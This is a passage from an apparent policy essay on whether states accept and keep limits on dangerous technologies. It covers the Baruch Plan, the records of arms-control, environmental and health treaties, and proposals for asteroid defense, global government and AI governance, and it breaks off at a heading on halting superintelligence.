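The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted world government, and he was willing to have the United States use its atomic monopoly to get it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that he called on the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for peace. One audience member remembered him going further and saying that America had to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, because a later war would be infinitely more devastating. This is a single recollection. Threatening war to get an agreement is different from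 starting a war, but the threat would work only if the Soviet Union believed it, so a government that followed Russell's plan would have had to be ready to attack.

James Burnham proposed destroying the Soviet Union through political subversion, with air strikes only if that failed. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot suggested that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the American plan for atomic control.

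The United States could hardly have carried out such threats. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that war would have killed millions of Soviet people, and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.

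### How international ownership would have worked

The Soviet Union agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American proposal, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired them. In March 1946 they published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), commonly known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

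The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan, which was to ban atomic bombs and send inspectors to check compliance. Making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognize a new kind of factory.

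So the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself:

1. The Authority takes control of uranium and thorium. No chain reaction can start without uranium, so every route to a bomb passes through this step.
2. It owns and runs the plants that produce plutonium or separate uranium, and it alone may do research on atomic explosives.
3. It supplies countries with "denatured" fuel, treated to make it hard to use in bombs, for research and power reactors that it licenses.
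4. Anyone else who mines uranium or builds a dangerous plant has broken the rules, whatever purpose they give.

The last rule is clever because it makes violations easy to recognize. Suppose there were 200 national reactors, one of which secretly supplied a bomb program. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching it, but also wrongly suspected 5 percent of the other 199, they would raise about eleven false alarms for every true one. Few governments would risk war on such evidence. If no nation may own such a reactor, its existence alone proves a violation. The consultants called the opening of a national mine a "red light" for this reason, and expected the warning to come early enough for other countries to act.

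The consultants also planned for failure. An international guard could give the Authority's plants little more than token protection, but the plants would be spread among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize those on theirs. Deudney's virtual arsenal relies on the same kind of balance. The consultants also suggested that a body such as the International Court of Justice could hear evidence about suspicious sites outside the Authority's reach and ask the host state to admit inspectors.

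The technical assumption that denaturing worked was wrong. A 1972 study for the U.S. Congress pointed out that nobody had shown in 25 years that it did. Without denaturing, a country with a licensed power reactor might already have had material for a bomb, and the line between safe and dangerous activities would have been much harder to draw.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations such as building a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so he thought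 there would be no time for long debate. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control and punishment was working.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop the other powers from fighting. But the veto also protected against a hostile majority. The Soviet Union and Poland held two of the commission's twelve seats, and a Soviet scientific adviser expected that any controlling body would in practice be American.

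The order of the plan's steps was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its secret scientific progress and its secret uranium supplies, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto and attribute it to Baruch, who made a survey of uranium one of the Authority's earliest tasks. But a more tactful negotiator would have faced the same problem, because Barnard and colleagues had already put control of raw materials first. They had also assured their government that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons.

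Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. By the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he was saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions too. This was a small concession, because the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions against itself.

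The Soviet Union shifted its position on inspection in the six months after Baruch's speech, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that neither side "budged an inch." That description fits the order of steps. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved within two days. However, the bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union kept its veto. Molotov was mainly answering American criticism that the Soviet proposals lacked any international control.

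At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based largely on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council.) The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but the endorsement was not binding.

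The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the commission's work in November. Two American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1945 that a Soviet bomb would take three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had guessed twenty years. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to hurry, and many of them didn't realize how little time the United States had to bargain with its monopoly.

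### The veto in the United Nations Charter

The same great powers had agreed to found the United Nations only a year before Baruch spoke. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the permanent members' veto. Smaller countries, led by Australia, tried to narrow the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring, but the great powers said there would be no organization without it. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the other delegates that they would be destroying it if they rejected the veto. Fifty countries signed the Charter on 26 June, six weeks before Hiroshima. The US Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations, approved it by 89 votes to 2.

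The United States had insisted on the veto as much as the Soviet Union had. A year later, Baruch was asking Moscow to give up that protection in cases involving the most powerful weapon in existence. The United States would also have lost its veto over atomic violations, but it could count on a majority.

The Charter gives Premise 5 some support, since states accepted a new worldwide institution within months, while the memory of a catastrophe was fresh. But they accepted it because it could not coerce the great powers. An authority over atomic weapons had to be able to coerce them, or at least to give other states enough warning to do so.

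### Was there an opening?

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) describes the Baruch Plan as an attempt to avert permanent nuclear terror, and says its failure fulfilled Baruch's own prophecy. People who think a real chance was missed can point to several mistakes. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it existed, but neither did. Truman avoided discussing it clearly with Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. Truman then put Baruch, who knew little about atomic energy, in charge of policy, and soon regretted the choice.

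None of this shows that Stalin would have accepted a better offer. He knew about the American project from spies and began a crash program of his own in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

Near misses show how dangerous the failure to control atomic weapons may have been, but they are not evidence that an agreement was possible. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If agreement was possible in 1946, the world has relied on such luck for decades when it did not have to. International control would have had dangerous moments too. Governments would have watched one another for signs of a seizure of nuclear plants, knowing that whoever moved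 first might have a bomb within a year.

Zaidi and Dafoe think no opening existed. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. American forces were shrinking quickly, and officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Stalin would not let foreign inspectors move freely around his country, and he had some reason to refuse. American planners could not find Soviet atomic plants to bomb, and an inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have given them a list of targets.

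Negotiators often overcome mistrust by splitting a bargain into small exchanges, so that neither side risks much at a time. This was difficult in the atomic negotiations because neither side could take back what it disclosed, whether the location of Soviet plants or American knowledge of how to build a bomb. Each side wanted the other to make the irreversible move first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, draws a similar lesson, citing an argument that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

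On this view, near misses may have been terribly dangerous, but they were a consequence of a rivalry that no diplomat could have ended in 1946. Its defenders need not believe that deterrence was safe, but they must explain why only a very different world would have produced agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that such a world might have been one in which Stalin died in 1945, there were fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or the two superpowers were equally strong.

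Others conclude that the plan was unnecessary, because the superpowers deterred each other and later agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of the bomb without international ownership. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology.

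Defenders of deterrence have the most to explain about luck. They must hold that officers like Petrov would nearly always have made the right decision, so that the near misses were never very near. The long peace is weak evidence for this. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding one from 1949 to 2026. If it had been 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 93 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now favor the lower one by only about two to one. (A nuclear war would probably have left survivors to record it, so this evidence is less biased than the record of past predictions of extinction.)

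The evidence best supports the view that neither government would have accepted the full plan in 1946. A smaller agreement may still have been possible, and the danger afterward may still have been great. The history also complicates premise 2. Russell and others were right that the American monopoly would end soon, and with it the chance to prevent an arms race. The superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. But the ruin that many expected did not follow, and a different opportunity appeared. Once both superpowers had arsenals, each had something similar to give up, so it was easier to design limits that treated them alike.

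### How far the comparison extends

In 1946, only the United States had the bomb, and only it and the Soviet Union really had to agree. They failed to, so a small number of parties does not guarantee a deal. Governments would have more actors to control today, because many laboratories can alter viruses and private companies do most of the work on AI. But Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew far more about one another than Truman and Stalin had, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

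Atomic weapons are unusually easy to detect because they require a scarce metal and enormous plants. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, notes that atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, while weaponized AI is likely to be neither. Advanced chips could play part of the role that uranium played in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. If an international body owned every large data center, the discovery of a national one would be a warning sign. The comparison fails once a dangerous model exists, because people can copy a model but must produce each kilogram of plutonium separately. Viruses present a similar problem because they copy themselves. Even with atomic weapons, spotting the warning signs required access to the country. The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence officers, who had been trying to watch a closed country from outside.

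International ownership is harder today because the dangerous technologies already have civilian uses. In 1946 atomic power was still only a hope, so the Authority would have displaced almost no existing business. Even so, mining executives lobbied Baruch against international ownership of uranium mines, and he left more of the mining to private companies. Today, an authority that took over the dangerous stages of AI development or virus research would take over much of a working industry.

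The speed of technical change affects the rules as well as the negotiations. Barnard and colleagues thought control was feasible partly because uranium would remain the only practical starting point for a decade or two. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit on computing power would need frequent tightening. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring little extra advantage once a country can reliably retaliate, and they see no such plateau for AI. Deterrence may have made the Baruch Plan unnecessary, but it worked between rivals who could both stay secure without further advances.

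## Which limits on states have held, and why

States never adopted the Baruch Plan, but they have since accepted many other limits, including some on nuclear weapons. Premise 5 requires limits to hold once accepted, and there are now several decades of evidence on how often they do.

### What the average treaty achieves

The widest survey of what treaties achieve is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper in the journal PNAS by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that his team screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. A co-author told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

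*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labor, perhaps because repressive governments get diplomatic credit for signing treaties and face few consequences for ignoring them.

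The team compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Only enforcement seemed to help. This suggests that the mildest limits on sovereignty, such as duties to report and accept inspections, may do little on their own, since they are forms of transparency and oversight.

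The finding about enforcement is weaker than it looks. States choose which treaties to join, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. If so, treaties with penalties would have good records even if the penalties did nothing. The survey also leaves out treaties between only two countries, which include most American-Soviet arms control agreements. Nearly universal treaties are also hard to study this way, because few countries remain outside them for comparison.

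OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?* replies to the legal scholar Eric Posner, who had dismissed human rights law as useless. The essay accepts much of his criticism of the treaties but questions his standard of comparison, since constitutions are vague too. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that the evidence must become better and broader, and that researchers have studied some treaties too little to show a benefit.

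A treaty against a rare catastrophe could also work without its effect showing up in statistics. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe then rises from 61 to 78 percent. Such a period would be only about 1.3 times as likely with this treaty as with a useless one, so it would be very weak evidence that the treaty worked. Evidence on such treaties therefore has to come mainly from individual cases.

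| Limit | What states gave up | How others learn of a breach | What can follow | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, except for five states | Inspection of nuclear material | Referral to the Security Council | Three months' notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical weapons | Routine inspections, and others on demand | Loss of rights under the treaty; referral to the UN | 90 days' notice |
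| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | No inspections | Complaint to the Security Council | Three months' notice |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports, and measurements of the air | Loss of trade and aid | A year's notice, after four years |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | Secrecy about dangerous outbreaks | National and unofficial reports | Criticism | No exit clause, but states can reject amendments |
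| European Union | Sole control of trade policy and much other law | Complaints, national courts and the European Commission | Court judgments and fines | Two years' notice, unless all agree on another date |

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, although they promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise never to build a bomb, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

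In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A temporary limit can therefore become permanent if the states bound by it agree.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programs. Inspections probably helped by reassuring governments that their neighbors were not building nuclear weapons, but nobody can separate this effect from the influence of the superpowers.

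North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it declared, and the following year they asked to see two suspicious sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. As Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recounts, North Korea withdrew again in 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many members do not recognize the withdrawal. (Finke gives the notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three.)

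North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within days. Inspectors had raised the alarm 14 years earlier, so detection was not the main failure. Other governments had plenty of time to act but no acceptable way to stop the program, because China opposed tough sanctions and an attack could have led North Korea to shell Seoul.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI, but it is too generous when it describes the nuclear system's rules as enforced as well as verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains the IAEA's limits better, noting that the agency works with states' consent and cannot enforce anything alone, and that a similar agency for AI would have the same problem.

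Later events have made leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty look more attractive. The United States and Israel bombed Iran, a member, in 2025 and again in 2026. Nobody has attacked North Korea since it built its bomb. A government that feared an attack could reasonably conclude that a bomb would protect it better than membership.

### Chemical inspections that nobody demands

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats its members alike, so the great powers also had to give up their chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. It conducted over 5,500 in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. These routine inspections are cooperative and check what a state has declared.

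The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a much stronger tool for undeclared sites, the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice, though it can cover equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A state with milder doubts can seek clarification through the Council, and can request a special session of all members if it is not satisfied after 60 days.

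In the treaty's first 24 years, no state demanded a challenge inspection, not even the United States, which repeatedly accused Iran of violations. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of a site, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The accused may retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. The longer states go without demanding an inspection, the more hostile the first demand will seem. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent and to spell out which rights a violator would lose.

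Syria, the hardest test of the Chemical Weapons Convention, joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. By the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites after an attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one target and argues that the three governments should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. An inspection would have been lawful and killed nobody, but it could not have stopped Assad from using weapons hidden elsewhere.

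In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. It was the first time the organization's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Russia's veto protected Syria in the Security Council. The treaty's members took away Syria's vote in 2021, but that penalty was trivial for a government fighting to survive.

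Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors work. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports the first confirmed destruction of Syrian chemical weapons since 2014. The members restored Syria's vote in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The change of government brought cooperation that the treaty's penalties had not, although the treaty meant that trained inspectors were ready when Syria began to cooperate.

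The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may not be able to finish its work because it is short of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its share. A powerful member can weaken a limit on all states by withholding money, without leaving the treaty or breaking its central ban.

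### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons that could kill far more people than chemical ones, but it has no inspectors. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reports around 500 staff for the chemical weapons treaty and three for the biological one.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972. It then expanded its biological weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded in 1973. In 1979, an anthrax leak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth, but it could not demand an inspection, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the program, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted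 the violation in 1992.

Secrecy also made it easy to believe that the other side was cheating. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had been convinced the Americans had a secret program too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet program and removed one of its justifications.

Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research. This was a serious objection, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and can destroy the evidence quickly. But rejecting the draft left the convention with no inspections. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that existing law could already require companies to screen orders for synthetic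 DNA, but that states will probably find it hard to agree on new or wider duties.

No state has withdrawn from the convention, but this is weak evidence of compliance, since a government that can cheat in secret has no reason to leave.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol has phased out about 98 percent of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments first agreed only to cooperate on research, in the 1985 Vienna Convention, and accepted binding cuts two years later. A two-thirds majority of members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the new schedule also binds those who voted against it, though in practice members have worked by consensus.

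The protocol also bans members from trading the listed chemicals, and some products that contain them, with non-members. This made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country would gain $2 billion a year by staying out, but would lose $5 billion a year from the ban if every other country joined. If the loss rises in proportion to the members' share of the country's trade, joining pays once that share passes 40 percent. Governments had good reason to enforce the ban, because it protected their own companies from competitors who ignored the rules.

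Under the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, poorer countries had longer to comply and got help from a fund that richer members paid for. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes turned out to be affordable. According to Finke, no country has left the treaty.

Breaches are also visible from outside. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, without anyone needing permission to enter a Chinese factory. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

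Hoffman's team found no average effect for environmental treaties, so the Montreal Protocol is an exception. The Paris Agreement on climate change is more typical. It has no trade measures comparable to Montreal's, and the United States has left it twice. Finke notes that only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted their new plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

### The dispute over pandemic rules

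The International Health Regulations of 2005 require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also use unofficial reports, and its director-general can declare an emergency over the affected country's objections. These rules reduce a state's control over information about its territory. But the WHO cannot penalize governments that hide an outbreak or ignore its advice.

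Governments can suffer for obeying international rules. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries imposed bans on travel from South Africa within days, against the WHO's advice. A country that expects such bans has a reason to delay its next report.

In 2024, WHO members amended the regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help states carry out the rules. Amendments bind every party that does not reject them by a deadline. The United States rejected these in July 2025, arguing that they would let the WHO interfere in American health policy. The amendments give the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The notice period for US withdrawal from the WHO ended in January 2026.

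The WHO's Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is legally binding, but it explicitly protects sovereignty. It gives the WHO no authority to change national laws or to make governments close borders, require vaccines or impose lockdowns. This concession probably helped it to pass, with 124 votes in favor, none against and 11 abstentions in committee. But it also left the agreement with no power over a government that mishandles an outbreak, and it did not bring in the most powerful country, the United States, which had already left the negotiations.

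States cannot sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they finish its annex on sharing pathogens. The annex is a wider version of the bargain that ended Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses. Companies that join the system would offer the WHO about 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. In May 2026 members gave themselves another year to finish the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival plans from African countries and the European Union, which differ over who should hold the samples and genetic data and when a company's duties begin. More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts, and members disagree about whether to include such contracts in the annex or let the WHO negotiate each one later.

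The September round ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were still discussing what "pathogens with pandemic potential" means, and that some saw no reason to rush. Another round followed in November. If WHO members meet their May 2027 target, seven years will have passed since the Covid-19 pandemic began, and countries will still have to ratify the agreement. The pandemic killed millions of people and made states willing to negotiate, but much of that willingness disappeared before there was an agreement to sign.

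### The European Union

The members of the European Union have given up more sovereignty by consent than any other group of independent states. On many subjects, a law passes if at least 55 percent of the member governments, representing at least 65 percent of the population, vote for it, and it then binds the others.

The European Union has no army to enforce its laws and relies mainly on its members' own courts. A company that loses business because a government breaks the rules can sue that government in the country's own courts. The European Commission can also take a government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for refusing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. When Poland did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

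British voters chose to leave the European Union in June 2016. The departure was lawful and peaceful, but Britain's official forecaster has estimated that it will reduce the country's long-run productivity by about 4 percent. No other member has left since. The right to leave did not destroy the Union, partly because members that leave lose valuable benefits.

But EU members have kept their most dangerous powers. Most decisions on foreign and defense policy still require unanimity, and France alone controls its nuclear weapons. The 1957 treaty that set up Euratom, the European atomic energy community, made the community the legal owner of its members' plutonium and enriched uranium, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal report had proposed for the whole world. But the treaty exempted material for military use, so states gave up little security by agreeing to common ownership.

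### What the lasting limits have in common

Under the limits that worked best, the Montreal Protocol and European law, outsiders have a good chance of noticing a breach and a practical way to respond without a Security Council vote. Members that leave would also lose trade or money they receive every year. Inspections under the nuclear and chemical treaties work well for what states declare, but punishing a violator depends on the great powers. The biological treaty has the same weakness and no inspections.

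This may partly confuse cause and effect. States may have accepted strong rules in the successful cases because they had little desire for what the rules prohibited. Affordable substitutes made it easier to give up ozone-destroying chemicals, and most generals had come to see chemical weapons as less useful than conventional ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence against this explanation, because nuclear weapons are extremely valuable to a government that fears attack, yet nearly all the members have gone without them. But many of the states most able to build nuclear weapons were already protected by another state's.

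Equal treatment seems to matter less than one might expect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal and has held fairly well, while the Biological Weapons Convention treats states equally and failed to restrain the Soviet Union. A right to leave does not usually destroy a treaty, but it is dangerous when two rivals make up most of the membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's departure, whereas the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when the United States left in 2002.

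Evidence from ordinary problems applies best to existential risks when it concerns how governments behave. Governments do more for a treaty that benefits them every year, and they are reluctant to accuse a powerful state or spend money on inspectors. There is no reason to expect them to act differently when the danger is existential, except that fear might make them more willing to pay.

Past limits are a poor guide to how much failure would be acceptable when the risk is existential. Trade rules work because a country harmed by a breach can retaliate until the offender stops, but nobody could retaliate after extinction. The ozone layer could survive some illegal factories. North Korea is the only one of about 190 members to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would be an excellent record for most treaties, and the world has so far lived with its nuclear weapons because other states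 can deter it. For dangers that deterrence cannot contain, such as an escaped virus or an uncontrollable AI system, the other members would have to detect violations earlier, in the laboratory or the data center, and act before any harm was visible, which they had 14 years to do in North Korea's case.

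## What current proposals would take from states

Few existing treaties let anyone close a laboratory or data center before it does harm. Several recent proposals would, and some are detailed enough to show what governments would lose and whether they could later change their minds.

### Defending the planet from asteroids

In *Why a World State Is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense* (2019), the political theorist Pavel Dufek argues that even asteroid defense would need a global authority able to coerce states. Asteroid defense seems an easy case for voluntary cooperation, because an asteroid threatens everyone and serves nobody's interests. Dufek takes no position on whether a world state would be a good thing, and argues only that people who want a reliable defense must accept one.

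Dufek's argument starts with free-riding. Contributions from 150 of the world's 200 or so states might be enough to build a defense system, but those states might stop paying once they saw that the others suffered no penalty. Profits from space mining would come too late to fund the system, which must be ready before anyone spots a dangerous asteroid. A single election could end a country's voluntary contributions, so Dufek thinks a global tax would be the most secure source of money. A tax requires a body that can punish states for not paying. Deflecting an asteroid may also take nuclear explosives, and he doubts that states would cooperate without an impartial authority to control the explosives.

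Dufek worries about this authority. If its task always came first, the emergency would never end, and whoever could declare it would in effect be sovereign over everything else. Experts would make the decisions, and voters could hardly contest them. He complains that advocates of asteroid defense promise both safety and decentralized democracy, which he thinks are incompatible.

The main objection is that the great powers could pay for the defense themselves, especially if they could keep its technological and commercial benefits from countries that did not help. Dufek replies that technology spreads through trade and theft, so these benefits would not hold a coalition together for long. One event since 2019 favors the objection. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, without a global tax or a world authority.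 But Dimorphos is only about 160 meters wide, and a much larger asteroid might require nuclear explosives.

Even if Dufek is right, this danger alone does not justify a world authority. Ord puts the total natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000. A world authority that removed all of it would still do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than one in 9,000, assuming such a tyranny would destroy 90 percent of the future's value. An agreement on who may use nuclear explosives in space, and on whose orders, would address the most serious problem and require states to give up far less.

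### Global government by 2150

The historian Michael Bess would build a much broader authority, but slowly. His book *Planet in Peril* begins with measures that governments can adopt right away, moves on to new international tools for the late twenty-first century, and reaches global government only in the twenty-second. The chapter on this last stage, *Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships* (2022), describes a federal system that might exist in 2150. Weighted voting would replace the veto throughout the United Nations, and the Security Council would reflect the world's economic and military power. A world constitution would set the rules, and a world court would settle disputes. New UN offices would deal with emerging technologies and climate change, alongside a more dynamic World Health Organization.

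Any of the five permanent members could block this plan, because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all of them. Bess expects escalating dangers and crises to persuade them. The years of negotiation since Covid-19 suggest that fear can fade before governments finish a text, although a series of crises might have a stronger effect than one.

The slow pace also carries a risk. If existential risk is one in six per century and spread evenly, humanity has about a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe before 2150. Bess's early measures would have to reduce that risk until then, so his plan at first relies most on the steps that take the least from states. If AI settles who holds power within the next few decades, a global government founded in 2150 would also come too late to affect that.

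### Five proposals for AI

Most AI proposals assume that there is much less time. The five below differ widely in how much control they would take from states.

| Proposal | What states give up | Who decides | Enforcement | How a state leaves | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence halt | Large-scale AI training, some AI research, secrecy about chips | The United States and China jointly | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | A year's notice, and the loss of its AI chips | As soon as possible, for decades if necessary |
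| Five-year limit | Large-scale AI training | The signatories | Mostly reputation | Four months' notice | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Joint AI project | Large-scale AI training outside the project | Member states, with 52 percent of votes for the United States | Loss of AI trade | It loses AI trade if it then trains large models | Before AGI, with new terms within five years after it |
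| Open global investment | The host's freedom to seize AI companies | Shareholders and the host government | Ordinary courts | It sells its shares | Can start now |
| Threshold convention | A month of AI development, then whatever new treaties cover | An expert panel on the date, mainly the United States on the terms | For the new treaties to settle | For the new treaties to settle | When AI is about to speed up research dramatically |

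### Halting the development of superintelligence

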